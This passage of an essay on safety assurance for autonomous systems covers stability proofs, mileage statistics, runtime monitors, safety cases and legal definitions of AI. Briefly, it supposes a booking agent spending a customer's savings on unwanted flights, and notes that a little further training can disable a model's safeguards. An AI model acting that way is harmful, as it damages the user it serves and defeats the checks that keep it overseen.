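The result is negative everywhere except at the centre, so V keeps falling and the vehicle approaches the centre from any starting point. Control engineers call V a Lyapunov function. It falls like the energy of a ball that friction brings to rest at the bottom of a bowl.

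A steady wind can keep the vehicle away from the centre for ever, so the engineer needs a different argument to show that it stays within 1 metre. She can use a barrier certificate, a function that is negative wherever the vehicle may start, positive wherever it would be unsafe, and unable to rise through zero. If the vehicle starts within half a metre of the centre, B = x² − 1 has the right sign in both regions. To show that B cannot rise through zero, she checks the edge of the safe region, where x is 1 or −1:

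dB/dt = 2x·(−0.5x + w) = −1 + 2xw ≤ −1 + 0.4 = −0.6

B is falling there, so a vehicle that reached the edge would already be moving back.

This calculation covers every allowed starting position and every pattern of gusts within the limit, which no amount of testing could do. But it holds only for this model, these disturbances and this controller. Gusts that add 0.6 m/s could push the vehicle almost 1.2 metres off centre. If the controller learned to correct more gently and k fell to 0.15, the original gusts could push the vehicle 1.3 metres off centre. The model also leaves out the time the camera takes to measure x, and with a delay, the vehicle can leave the road even under an otherwise good steering rule.

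*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) advises developers to use formal proofs with caution and to combine them with tests. A correct proof can still mislead if the model does not resemble the real vehicle and its surroundings closely enough, or if the mathematical property differs from what the writers of the safety requirement intended.

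### Choosing the proof before the controller

Behaviour-based robots link perception to action through several simple behaviours, such as avoiding obstacles or heading for a target. In the subsumption architecture, some behaviours can override others. In *A Methodology for Provably Stable Behaviour-based Intelligent Control*, Harper and Winfield propose a mathematical basis for designing such robots and argue that it could suit safety-critical work. They use Lyapunov stability to interpret safety, which here means that nothing bad ever happens, and liveness, which means that something good eventually happens. For the vehicle, staying within a metre of the centre would be a safety property and getting back to the centre a liveness property.

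Engineers usually design a controller first and then look for a Lyapunov function, which can be hard to find. Harper and Winfield, in *Direct Lyapunov design*, choose the function first and then look for a controller that fits it. For example, an engineer could choose V = x² and require that dV/dt = −V. Then 2x·dx/dt = −x², so dx/dt = −0.5x, which is the steering rule above. Motors produce forces and cannot set a speed instantly, so Harper and Winfield also extend Lyapunov's method to let designers define a behaviour directly by the forces it requires.

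Harper and Winfield (2006), in *Designing intelligent control systems for safety critical applications*, add that these controllers' simple structure should make their possible failures easier to analyse. However, the designer has to express safety as a quantity that shrinks or stays below a limit. This is easy for a vehicle's position in a lane, but it is hard to see which quantity should shrink when the vehicle is considerate towards a man at the kerb.

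Researchers have also proved stability for some controllers that contain neural networks. Mobility Engineering Tech's *Creating and Verifying Stable AI-Controlled Systems in a Rigorous, Flexible Way* describes such work at MIT. The team left uncertain environments and disturbances, such as a gust of wind hitting a drone, to future research, and also wanted to extend the method from lidar readings to camera images.

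Network size also limits what can be verified. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, report that methods that calculate approximate bounds could handle up to about 10,000 hidden neurons, the units between a network's input and its output. Modern networks in real systems had millions. Many of these methods prove only that small changes to an image don't change its label. Such a check does not require a definition of "pedestrian", but a network that consistently labels a pedestrian as a road sign could pass it.

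### How many miles without a death

An engineer can count an automated vehicle's failures on the road instead of analysing its software, but she has to define which events count as failures and which miles count as evidence. In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculate how far automated vehicles would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers, using a US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles.

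If deaths occur at random at a constant rate of λ per mile, the probability of driving n miles without one is e^(−λn). To have 95% confidence that a vehicle is no worse than human drivers, the engineer needs a record so long that a vehicle with the human death rate would have only a 5% chance of achieving it:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so n = ln(20)/λ ≈ 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred vehicles driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover the required distance without a death. If one death occurred, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles. Some comparisons that Kalra and Paddock consider would take hundreds of billions of miles. They conclude that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before the vehicles go on sale.

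Even a vehicle much safer than human drivers could fail this test. A vehicle with half the death rate of human drivers has only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, and one with a tenth of that rate has a 74% chance.

The vehicle's behaviour has to stay the same for all 275 million miles. If the developer updated the software every month, its fleet would have to drive more than 9 million miles a day to cover that distance between updates. At 200 miles a day each, that would take about 46,000 vehicles. Waymo reports that its driverless vehicles had covered roughly the required distance by June 2026, but this took several years, during which the software changed.

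An engineer who wants to count the miles a vehicle drove before an update has to show which behaviour the update does not change. Even a small change in the code may affect how the vehicle brakes, but restarting the count would be unreasonable if the update only corrected a street name. A vehicle that continued to learn on the road would be harder to assess, because it might change after each journey, and each version would then have completed only one.

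*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 message to a mailing list on system safety, raises a different objection to Kalra and Paddock's calculation, which is that it considers only a vehicle's driving record. Developers take many precautions before putting a vehicle on the road, so they already have some confidence in it. The message describes research on how much that confidence increases with accident-free driving.

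Suppose a vehicle's death rate is either 0.1 or 2 per 100 million miles, and earlier tests have made the engineer 90% confident that it is 0.1. After 100 million miles without a death, she should be 98% confident. If she had started at 50%, she should be only 87% confident after the same test. Strong claims remain hard to prove because the result depends heavily on how much confidence engineers can justify before the driving starts.

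Simulation can supply some of that earlier confidence. Developers can simulate fog, rare events and crashes without endangering anyone, and can run far more tests than on a road. But they have to show that the simulation resembles the road in the ways that affect the software. Bensalem and colleagues point out that a picture that looks photo-realistic to a person is not necessarily realistic.

### A second controller that takes over

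Engineers can limit what a learned controller is able to do when they can neither analyse it nor wait for millions of miles of test driving. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) recommend the Simplex architecture in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*. The learned controller normally drives the vehicle, while a runtime monitor checks conditions that engineers have specified. If the vehicle is about to violate one of these conditions, the monitor switches control to a simpler fallback controller that engineers have verified.

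In the lane example, suppose the monitor starts the handover when the vehicle is 0.7 metres from the centre, and the handover takes 0.2 seconds. If the vehicle can never move sideways faster than 1 m/s, it will be at most 0.9 metres from the centre when the simple steering rule takes over. The barrier calculation shows that from there it cannot go beyond 1 metre. This holds however badly the learned controller was steering, so the engineer can prove it without analysing the controller's neural network.

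The proof fails if the handover takes 0.4 seconds, because the vehicle could be 1.1 metres off before the fallback takes over. It also fails if the measurement of x is wrong. Hawkins and colleagues want the monitor to be independent of the components it checks, but they allow it to use the same inputs, which can be dangerous. Suppose the learned controller makes a dangerous error on one journey in 10,000, and the monitor misses one such error in 100. If the misses are unrelated to the cause of the errors, a dangerous error gets past the monitor on one journey in a million. But if low sun dazzles a camera that supplies both the controller and the monitor, the monitor may miss nearly every error, leaving the rate close to one in 10,000.

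According to Hawkins and colleagues, one of the biggest challenges is defining the conditions that the monitor should check. The minimum distance defined by Responsibility-Sensitive Safety could serve as a condition, but "respond appropriately to pedestrians" could not. The fallback must itself be safe. A city taxi can often stop at the side of the road, but an aircraft in flight needs a different fallback.

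### Learning within bounds

In *Establishing a Framework for Dynamic Risk Management in ‘Intelligent’ Aero-Engine Control*, Kurd, Kelly and colleagues discuss SCANN, a neural network that controls an aircraft engine and can learn while the engine is running. One of the hazards is surge, a violent pulsation of the air in the engine that can reduce thrust or destroy the engine. SCANN's output always stays within limits that engineers derive from a hazard analysis before deployment.

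Limits of this kind can keep a proof valid while a controller learns. The barrier calculation for the lane works for any k above 0.2, even if k changes over time. The vehicle can therefore adjust its steering freely as long as the software keeps k at or above, say, 0.25.

Kurd and colleagues worry that an unexpected event could make fixed limits wrong. In their example, an aircraft engine's normal objectives include a turbine blade temperature of 813°C and a surge margin of 6.6%, which measures how far the engine is from surging. To avoid an imminent collision, the aircraft may need all the thrust the engine can give. It could then be safer for the controller to accept 1,730°C and a margin of 1% than to keep to the normal limits, which might protect the engine but allow the collision.

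They propose software that revises the limits in flight. It would rank the current risks and search for controller settings that reduce the most serious ones. Before applying any settings, it would predict their effects with a detailed model of the engine. To save time, the search would start from a catalogue of conditions, such as overheated blades, that are unexpected in a well-maintained engine but that safety engineers had foreseen.

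The safety argument then depends on the model, which has to stay accurate as the engine wears out or breaks. Faulty sensors could also make the software choose the wrong limits. Kurd and colleagues acknowledge that both the modelling and the evidence need much more work. Fixed limits are easier to defend for a machine that can stop safely when the limits no longer suit the conditions. Revising the limits makes more sense for an aircraft engine, because switching it off may be the most dangerous option.

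### Which guarantees are achievable

The case for provable guarantees is that a proof can cover cases nobody has tested and does not require hundreds of millions of miles. Bensalem and colleagues doubt that developers can get the strongest guarantees for systems that learn. They regard a deterministic guarantee, which rules out failures altogether, as infeasible in practice because the environment is uncertain. A probabilistic guarantee would rule out failures with a certain probability, but they know of no practical way to obtain a tight one. They therefore aim for a weaker, statistical guarantee:

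P(error ≤ ε) > 1 − δ

Here ε is the highest acceptable error rate and 1 − δ is the confidence that the true rate is no higher. Suppose a network correctly labels 3,000 images drawn at random from those it will receive in use. By the same calculation as for deaths per mile, the engineer can be 95% confident that its error rate is at most 0.1%. But at ten images a second, that still allows one error every 100 seconds on average. She has to work out which of these errors could make the vehicle hit someone.

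The error rate itself depends on two definitions:

error = the sum of O(x) over every input x that the network labels wrongly

O(x) is the probability that the system receives input x in use. Someone has to estimate these probabilities and decide which label is correct for each input. Two people may label the same half-hidden figure differently, and Bensalem and colleagues treat this disagreement as a source of error that training cannot remove.

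Bensalem and colleagues suggest obtaining the guarantee with a monitor that compares new inputs with past ones. The monitor groups similar past inputs according to whether the network labelled them correctly. It accepts the network's decision on a new input that resembles those the network got right, and rejects the decision if the input resembles those it got wrong. Engineers would estimate how often the monitor is wrong within each group, and how many future inputs will fall into a group they can rely on. They need both estimates because a monitor that rejected everything would be safe but useless. The method for combining the estimates is left to future work, so even this weaker guarantee is incomplete.

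They are persuasive about tasks such as recognising pedestrians, where nobody can fully state the property to prove. But the lane example shows that engineers can sometimes prove a property of the whole vehicle without showing that its network makes no errors. The proof still assumes that the wind never adds more than 0.2 m/s and that the measurement of x is accurate. Only observations can support those assumptions, and only with limited confidence. The claim that a real vehicle will stay in its lane is therefore probabilistic, even if one step in the argument is a theorem.

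### Combining the evidence in a safety case

Engineers can set out such mixed arguments in a safety case. The guidance by Hawkins and colleagues, which the University of York updated to version 1.1 in July 2026, describes how to build a safety case for an autonomous system in eight stages. Developers return to earlier stages as they learn more about the design.

Developers begin by describing the operating context, which includes the tasks the system will perform on its own, the conditions in which it will work, and the scenarios it may meet there. If the description for a shuttle bus includes "people" without distinguishing children from adults, developers may miss differences that affect safety. But too much detail produces more combinations than anyone can analyse. Nobody can list every scenario on a city street, so developers have to show that they have left out as few as possible.

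In stage 2, developers look for hazardous scenarios at each point where the system makes a decision. They compare the real situation with the software's estimate of it and consider each available action. For a vehicle approaching the crossing, part of this analysis might look like this.

| Person in the road | Software detects a person | Action | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Stop | Safe if the driver behind can stop too |
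| Yes | Yes | Drive on | Collision |
| Yes | No | Drive on | Collision |
| No | Yes | Stop | Unnecessary stop, with a risk of a collision from behind |
| No | No | Drive on | Safe |

The two collisions would look the same to a witness, but they have different causes and need different remedies. Better sensors might prevent the one where the software failed to detect the person, but not the one where it detected her and drove on.

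Stage 3 produces a safe operating concept, which states how the whole system must behave to deal with these scenarios. The concept can include tighter limits after a failure. For example, a shuttle that loses its long-range sensors might continue at low speed to a safe place. Developers need a definition of "sufficiently safe" here, but the guidance assumes that they already have one. This is a large assumption, because no option won a majority when the UK Law Commission asked the public whether an automated car should be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who causes no accidents, or safer than the average driver.

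Hawkins and colleagues want these requirements to be clear and unambiguous, but some of their examples are not. One requires that an insulin pump's alarms not "unnecessarily distract or disturb" intensive-care nurses. Two testers could disagree about "unnecessarily" as easily as about "appropriately".

In stage 4, developers divide each requirement among the parts of the system and check that the resulting requirements preserve its intent. A requirement to keep a safe distance, for example, becomes requirements on how early the sensors detect a car and how hard the brakes work. The semantic gap can reappear at this stage. In stage 5, developers justify the design, including its monitors and back-up parts. The back-ups have to differ from the originals, because identical parts have the same weaknesses.

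Stage 6 covers errors the chosen components can make even if the design meets every requirement. For instance, an office robot might fail to detect a translucent wall, so its developers could add a different type of sensor.

Stage 7 deals with a system that leaves the conditions for which its developers designed it. The system first has to recognise that it has left them, which can be difficult. A farm robot that can work in rain but not in snow, for example, may struggle to classify sleet, and a car may have to infer the amount of rain from the setting of its automatic wipers. Handing control to a person takes time. Hawkins and colleagues cite research in which drivers needed around 35 seconds to steer steadily again, and a vehicle at 50 km/h travels almost 500 metres in that time. Developers therefore need a strategy for keeping the risk low outside the intended conditions, such as having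 the system return to them as soon as possible.

Verification is stage 8, which changed the most in version 1.1. Developers use testing, formal proof, or both, and explain why the result is enough. They have to show that their tests cover each safety requirement, the relevant features of the environment, and rare but dangerous events. They also keep a log of what they did and any problems that arose.

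In the lane example, the barrier calculation would support the claim that the fallback controller keeps the vehicle within 1 metre of the centre. The wind limit would be a separate claim, which the engineer could support with measurements from the approved streets. Repeated tests would support the claim that the handover takes no more than 0.2 seconds. Miles without a collision would then make her somewhat more confident that she had not overlooked anything important. If a later update slowed the handover, she could see from the safety case which claim had failed and which evidence was still valid.

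The guidance covers only developers' work before a system goes into use, so it does not solve the problem of continued learning. Developers could include fixed bounds on the learning in the original safety case, as with the limit on k. Otherwise, they would have to find a way to check each change the system makes to itself, or repeat part of the assessment.

### Specifications drafted by AI

Writing all these requirements takes a lot of work, and Zheng and colleagues think foundation models could help. These are large AI models, such as language models, that developers train on broad data and adapt to many tasks. They could extract requirements from documents, suggest how to express them formally and identify missing assumptions.

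They could also help to specify what information one part of a system passes to another. Zheng and colleagues argue that a perception component should output its evidence, its uncertainty and the conditions in which its classification is reliable, along with a label such as "pedestrian", and that it should output "unknown" when those conditions do not hold. This helps only if the specification also defines how the vehicle must respond to an unknown object. The Tempe software, for example, treated "other" objects as stationary.

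Zheng and colleagues regard foundation models as assistants whose work engineers must check independently. A generated specification must be grammatically correct, consistent and possible to satisfy. Engineers should be able to trace it back to the original requirement, and they should compare it with how the system behaves.

These checks can still miss an error in meaning. Suppose the requirement is "the vehicle shall stop when somebody is on the crossing". A model might translate it into logic as "whenever somebody is on the crossing, the vehicle is stationary". No vehicle travelling at 50 km/h can satisfy this if a person steps out 10 metres ahead. Engineers would find the error by checking the rule against the vehicle's braking distance.

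The model might instead write "whenever somebody is on the crossing, the vehicle is stationary at some later time". A vehicle could satisfy this rule by hitting the person and parking an hour later. The rule is grammatical and possible to satisfy, and every recorded journey that ended with the vehicle parked would comply with it. An engineer could also prove that the vehicle meets it. To find the mistake, somebody has to read the formal version and ask whether it would protect the person on the crossing.

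## Do safety standards and laws need a definition of intelligence?

Several laws and standards now define artificial intelligence, generally without explaining what intelligence is. Their definitions describe what a machine does, how its developers built it, or how it compares with a person. The wording of a law may stand for years and bind thousands of manufacturers, whereas an engineer can correct a mistake in her own specification the same day she finds it.

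### The wording now in use

*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) traces most official definitions of an AI system to 2019 work by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which relied on an AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. Under the OECD's 2024 definition, an AI system is a machine that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, that can influence a physical or virtual environment. Its objectives may be explicit or implicit, and it may have much or little autonomy. Article 3(1) of the European Union's AI Act gives almost the same definition.

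The international standard ISO/IEC 22989 defines an AI system as an engineered system that generates outputs such as content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. The definition does not mention inference, so a thermostat arguably qualifies. Engineers built it, the occupant sets its objective, and its output is a decision to switch the heater on or off.

Other definitions compare machines with people. *One of the Biggest Problems in Regulating AI* (O'Shaughnessy, 2022) quotes a US Department of Defense strategy that defines AI as "the ability of machines to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence". NIST quotes a similar definition, which gives reasoning, learning and self-improvement as examples. Neither defines human intelligence. The set of tasks that "normally require" it also shrinks as people get used to machines doing them, as happened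 with arithmetic.

SAE J3016, the car industry's standard vocabulary for driving automation, does not use the idea of intelligence. It grades a vehicle from level 0 to level 5 by who does which part of the driving. At level 2, the vehicle steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road. At level 3, the vehicle does all the driving in stated conditions, and a person must take over when the vehicle signals. At level 4, it must also reach a safe state by itself if something goes wrong, and at level 5 it can do all this wherever a person could drive. The levels specify who has to react to a pedestrian but not how well the vehicle must react, so a vehicle can drive badly and still be level 4.

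The EU's Machinery Regulation requires an outside body to assess safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning. It is unclear whether this phrase covers a neural network whose behaviour evolved during training but no longer changes once it is in the factory.

The table applies each wording to the household thermostat and to an automated vehicle whose software stays fixed between updates.

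| Wording | Thermostat | Automated vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| OECD (2024) | Only if comparing a reading with a setting counts as inferring | Yes |
| EU AI Act, with its preamble | No | Yes |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Arguably yes | Yes |
| Comparison with human intelligence | No, for most people today | Yes |
| SAE J3016 | Does not apply | Level 4, if it needs no human fallback |
| Machinery Regulation, "self-evolving behaviour" | No | Does not apply on roads, and unclear for the same software in a factory truck |

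### Four controllers for one incubator

The AI Act's definition began to apply on 2 February 2025. The European Commission released draft guidelines on it four days later, according to the National Law Review's *Understanding the Scope of “Artificial Intelligence (AI) System” Definition* (2025), and adopted the final text in July. The *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means.

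Inference is the deciding element in the Act's definition. The Act's preamble excludes systems that merely carry out rules written entirely by people. Autonomy requires only some independence from human control, which almost any automatic device has. Learning after deployment is optional, because the definition states only that a system "may" adapt, whereas the IEEE task force of 1993 called learning essential.

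Suppose a manufacturer of incubators for premature babies can choose among four heater controllers. If any of them wrongly leaves the heater on full power, the air warms by half a degree a minute, going from 36°C to a dangerous 40°C in eight minutes.

The simplest controller is a fixed feedback loop, which sets the power in proportion to the gap between the target and measured temperatures. It follows a rule that engineers wrote, so it is not an AI system.

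Another controller uses hand-written rules from experienced nurses. The guidelines could support either classification, because they exclude software that follows fixed, human-programmed rules but include expert systems that reason from knowledge that specialists have encoded. Suppose one rule is "if the baby's skin cools while the air stays warm, the bedding is damp", and another is "if the bedding is damp, raise the power by a tenth". A program that combines these rules to reach a conclusion is probably an AI system. If a programmer combines them beforehand into "if the skin cools while the air stays warm, raise the power by a tenth", the program only executes an instruction and is probably not an AI system, even though the heater does the same thing in both cases.

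A numerical optimiser is harder to classify. Every minute, it uses an equation for the incubator to predict the temperature over the next half hour under many heater settings, and picks the settings with the smallest predicted error. The guidelines list "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that make software an AI system. But they exclude systems that improve or speed up established optimisation methods, and treat long use of a method as a sign that it is only "basic data processing". Engineers have controlled chemical plants in this way for decades, so the optimiser is probably outside the definition. It may stay outside even if a neural network replaces part of the equation to save time, because the guidelines exclude that too, although an error in the network could overheat the baby.

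The remaining controller is a neural network that learned from recordings of well-run incubators. It is an AI system even if it never changes after training. However, the guidelines exclude any system whose performance a basic statistical rule could match. Read literally, the Act might not cover a network that controls the temperature no better than a simple average, but would cover it again if the network were improved.

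| Controller | AI system? | High-risk duties under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed feedback loop | No | None |
| Hand-written rules | Yes if the software reasons from them, no if it only executes them | All or none |
| Numerical optimiser | Probably not | Probably none |
| Learned controller | Yes, unless a basic statistical rule would do as well | All |

The entries in the last column hold if the manufacturer gives the controller a safety function and an outside body must assess the incubator. The AI Act duties include managing risks throughout the product's life, checking the training data, keeping logs, arranging human oversight, and showing that the system is accurate and robust. Medical device law applies to all four incubators, so every manufacturer must address overheating. But the AI Act duties to keep logs and arrange oversight do not apply to the feedback loop, even though a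 log would be just as useful after an accident.

Demanding more evidence for the learned controller is reasonable because it has no short formula from which an engineer could calculate its responses. But if that is the reason, a better legal test would be whether engineers can work out the controller's response to every input. That test would treat a short set of combined rules like the feedback loop, and would treat an optimiser that contains a neural network like the learned controller.

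The consequences of a wrong classification are often small. A learned thermostat for a living room may be an AI system, but the Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act. In Conventus Law's *EU – Guidance On “AI systems”*, lawyers at Linklaters criticise the guidelines for leaving a large grey area, but suggest that it may not matter much because the heavy duties apply only to narrow categories, where the technology will often clearly be AI. This is reasonable for software that screens job applicants, but much less so for an incubator, where an old-fashioned controller can do the same job as a learned one.

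### What changed in 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). These duties now begin on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as incubators, a year later than planned.

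It also narrowed the term "safety component", which helps determine whether AI inside a product is high-risk. According to the preamble, an AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. A system intended solely for convenience, automation or better performance has no safety function, even inside a regulated product.

Suppose the incubator's manufacturer adds a learned module whose only stated purpose is to save electricity by lowering the heater's power. By this wording, the module has no safety function, yet it could chill the baby as badly as a faulty safety controller. The preamble also describes the term as covering systems that could harm people, so a regulator might still challenge the manufacturer's description. Lawmakers have moved the dispute from the word "intelligence" to the word "purpose", and a provider has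 some freedom in how it states a purpose. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that the Commission has issued separate draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk.

The Omnibus made a larger change for machinery, moving it from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, which lists product laws. Products in Section A have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements directly, while the requirements for Section B products enter later through each product's own legislation. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a manufacturer should therefore no longer need separate assessments under the AI Act and machinery law for a device such as a vision system that stops a machine when it detects a person.

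The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, but the Commission has until 2 August 2028 to add the high-risk AI requirements to it. Until then, a manufacturer must still meet the regulation's general safety requirements, and may use standards written for the AI Act to show compliance. EUROGIP considers that the change reorganises duties and need not weaken them, although this depends on what the Commission writes.

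Road vehicles were already in Section B. The automated vehicle is plainly an AI system, but the duty to show that it won't hit people comes mainly from vehicle law, so a perfect definition of AI in Article 3(1) would add little to what the vehicle's developer has to prove.

### Who is responsible, the model's maker or the system's?

The AI Act distinguishes AI models from AI systems and assigns duties to the provider of each, but it does not clearly define "model". Sun and colleagues reviewed over 80 official and technical documents, screened 896 academic records, and found many more definitions of systems than of models. The OECD changed its description of a model from a representation of the environment, such as a map, to the component that makes inferences.

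Sun and colleagues propose a boundary between model and system for software based on neural networks. The model consists of the learned numbers, called parameters, and the architecture that determines how to calculate with them. The system consists of one or more models, an interface to the outside world, and the configuration that connects them. A small add-on produced by further training belongs to the model. Standing instructions, a searchable database of documents and most simple filters belong to the system.

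In these terms, the two ARC Prize tests of GPT-6 Astra examined one model in two systems. Suppose a travel company builds a booking agent on another firm's model, and the agent spends a customer's savings on flights the customer did not want. If the company removed the step in which customers confirm a purchase, it changed the system, and the model's maker would have a good defence. If the company trained the model further, it changed the model and might itself count as the provider of a new one.

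The proposal does not determine how large a change must be to create a new model. Commission guidance suggests that a change may do so if it uses a third of the computing used for the original training. But a little further training can be enough to disable a model's safeguards, as Sun and colleagues point out, so computing power is a poor measure of how much more dangerous a model has become.

They test their boundary on three disputes. In September 2025, a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene material for profit. The developers had used another company's language model and argued that the model could already write such text. The court instead considered what the developers had added, including changes to the standing instructions and safety settings, and found that these additions had encouraged explicit conversations. The developers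 appealed.

Italy's data protection authority restricted ChatGPT in 2023, partly because OpenAI had used personal data to train it. OpenAI restored the service after giving users more information and rights, but did not say publicly whether it had removed the data from the model. OpenAI provided both the model and the service, so the authority knew whom to address. A company that only ran the service could not have removed the data from another firm's model.

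The remaining dispute concerned Clearview AI, which matches photos of faces against a database built from public websites. A US settlement restricted access to the database but not the sale of the matching algorithm, while European, Canadian and Australian authorities objected to the stored face data itself.

These cases are weaker evidence for a legal definition than they appear. The Shanghai court reached its verdict without one, and Sun and colleagues accept that differences in privacy law mainly explain the outcomes for Clearview. An investigator can still use the boundary to identify which company could have prevented the harm. In the booking agent case, she would ask who removed the confirmation step.

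### The case for a sharp definition

In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Pei Wang argues that nobody can work on AI without a definition, even those who dismiss the discussion. He separates a dictionary definition, which describes how people use a word, from a working definition, which states how a researcher intends to use it. If members of a project have different working definitions, they will make incompatible design decisions.

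Wang takes four requirements for a good working definition from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who applied them to probability. The definition should be close to ordinary usage, exact, fruitful and simple. To be close to ordinary usage, a definition of intelligence must not exclude normal human beings or be so broad that a sorting program qualifies. To be exact, it must not rely on other vague words, such as "mind" or "thinking". A fruitful definition guides research and helps solve existing problems. These requirements can conflict, and Wang accepts that researchers will weigh them differently.

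Safety engineers have good reason to want an exact definition of intelligence. In an exchange on a mailing list for safety specialists, Les Chambers's *AI and the virtuous test Oracle* (2023) cited the physicist Max Tegmark's definition of intelligence as the ability to accomplish complex goals. Bertrand Ricque, who works on safety standards, treated intelligence as the ability to solve complex problems and asked what a complex problem is. Chambers agreed that such a definition is hardly useful for deciding whether a product complies.

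The AI Act's definition meets Wang's usage requirement fairly well, since it leaves out sorting programs and thermostats. It does badly on exactness, as the optimiser shows, and it isn't simple, since it has seven elements and comes with dozens of paragraphs of guidance.

Wang reports, and partly accepts, the objection that sciences often get good definitions only after they mature; physicists, for example, did not wait for a definition of physics. Wang replies that research can continue without agreement on a definition, but that researchers still need to know the aim of their own project. O'Shaughnessy, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, goes further and holds that no single, universal definition of AI is possible. He wants policymakers to choose a definition for each purpose.

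Wang defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". This definition may be fruitful for somebody who wants to build a mind, but a safety law based on it could cover the wrong products. A vehicle whose software stays fixed between updates hardly adapts in this sense while it drives, so the law might exempt the vehicle and cover a harmless toy that learns its owner's name. Carnap's requirements still help a legislator if "fruitful" means that the law picks out the products that need extra evidence of safety.

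### Regulating the harm instead

Paul Waller, a visiting fellow at the University of Bradford, thinks legislators should stop trying to define AI. In an article written while the EU was still debating the AI Act, he argues that the term names a field of study, as "physics" does. Governments became interested in nuclear fission when people could use it to release energy, and they regulated that use rather than physics itself. Similarly, he thinks laws should cover actions that may harm people, whatever technology is involved.

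For the incubator, a legislator following Waller might require that the air never exceed 38°C for more than a minute. This requirement would apply to all four controllers, and a manufacturer couldn't avoid it by rewriting two rules as one. A tester would need only a thermometer and a clock to tell whether a recorded run broke it.

But the rule doesn't specify what evidence the tester should accept before a baby is put in the incubator. She might accept a calculation and a few tests with broken sensors for the feedback loop. For the neural network, she would want many more tests and perhaps an independent device that cuts off the heater. A regulator therefore still has to distinguish between technologies when deciding what counts as proof. Waller allows for this, since he wants regulators in each field to consider how new methods change the risks there, as they already do for medicines.

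Some harms are also much harder to specify than a temperature limit. The rule "do not frighten pedestrians" needs no definition of intelligence, but two testers could disagree about whether a vehicle meets it as easily as they could about whether it meets the rule "drive intelligently".

In the same mailing-list exchange, the safety engineer Phil Koopman proposed that if a machine replaces a person's judgement, its manufacturer should owe other people the same duty of care as that person did. Under this rule, a manufacturer is negligent if its vehicle has a collision that a careful driver would have avoided. Courts have spent decades working out what a reasonable person would do, and they usually blame a driver who runs a red light in a working car. Koopman would also hold the manufacturer responsible if it left a human supervisor with an impossible task. In the Tempe crash, this might have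 shifted some of the blame from the operator to Uber.

Koopman describes his rule as a minimum that does not guarantee safety. The rule mostly applies after someone has been harmed, and it gives engineers no number to design to. A human standard may also be too low. If a vehicle's radar can detect a person in fog that no driver could see through, a rule based on careful drivers would not require the vehicle to stop for that person. For machines that do things no person has ever done, such as trading thousands of contracts in seconds, courts would have no reasonable person to compare them with.

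### Human comparisons and technical capabilities

If a law does have to define AI, O'Shaughnessy sees a trade-off. A definition that compares machines with people is vague but lasts, while one that lists technical capabilities is easier to enforce but may soon be out of date. For example, an early OECD definition mentioned predictions, recommendations and decisions, but EU drafters had to add "content" a few years later, once programs that generate pictures and text had become common.

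Legislators also have to decide whether to include simple programs. In 2017, New York City created a task force to examine the city's use of automated decision systems. One city agency objected that the proposed definition might include formulas in a spreadsheet. The task force spent most of its eighteen months debating which systems to oversee.

Excluding simple programs also has a drawback, because they too can cause harm. In 2020, British officials used an algorithm to estimate the grades of pupils whose exams they had cancelled during the pandemic. It relied on decades-old statistical methods, but the public outcry over its results led senior civil servants to resign. The algorithm might well count as "basic data processing" under the Commission's guidelines. O'Shaughnessy would therefore begin with a broad scope and narrow it only if enforcement becomes impractical or a harm comes from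 particular complex algorithms.

He would resolve the trade-off by having the legislature pass a broad law based on a human comparison, while a specialist agency writes precise technical definitions that it can update quickly. This would suit the incubator, because an agency that knows medical devices could decide which evidence each type of controller needs. This arrangement only works if the agency has the authority to settle disputes. The Commission can revise its guidelines on Article 3(1) quickly, but a manufacturer who relies on them may still lose in court.

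### Thresholds for named capabilities

For their most powerful models, AI developers instead name a dangerous capability, define levels of it, and decide in advance what precautions each level requires. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, the highest in its Preparedness Framework. It gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full cyber capabilities.

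Under the April 2025 version of the framework, a model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and develop working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches this level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

This definition is a much better basis for action than "highly intelligent". It specifies the harm, so nobody has to decide whether Astra is intelligent. It also specifies how much human help the model may have, which matters because an expert with a weak tool can also break into a computer. Evaluators can test the model on real or simulated targets, and OpenAI has committed in advance to stronger safeguards if the model meets the definition.

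It is still less exact than a temperature limit. Evaluators have to decide which targets are well defended, how many count as "many", and what software, or harness, to use around the model. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores differed between its two harnesses, and a difference that large on a test of dangerous capabilities could put the same model on either side of a threshold. To learn what the model could do for a determined attacker, evaluators should therefore use the strongest harness that attacker could build.

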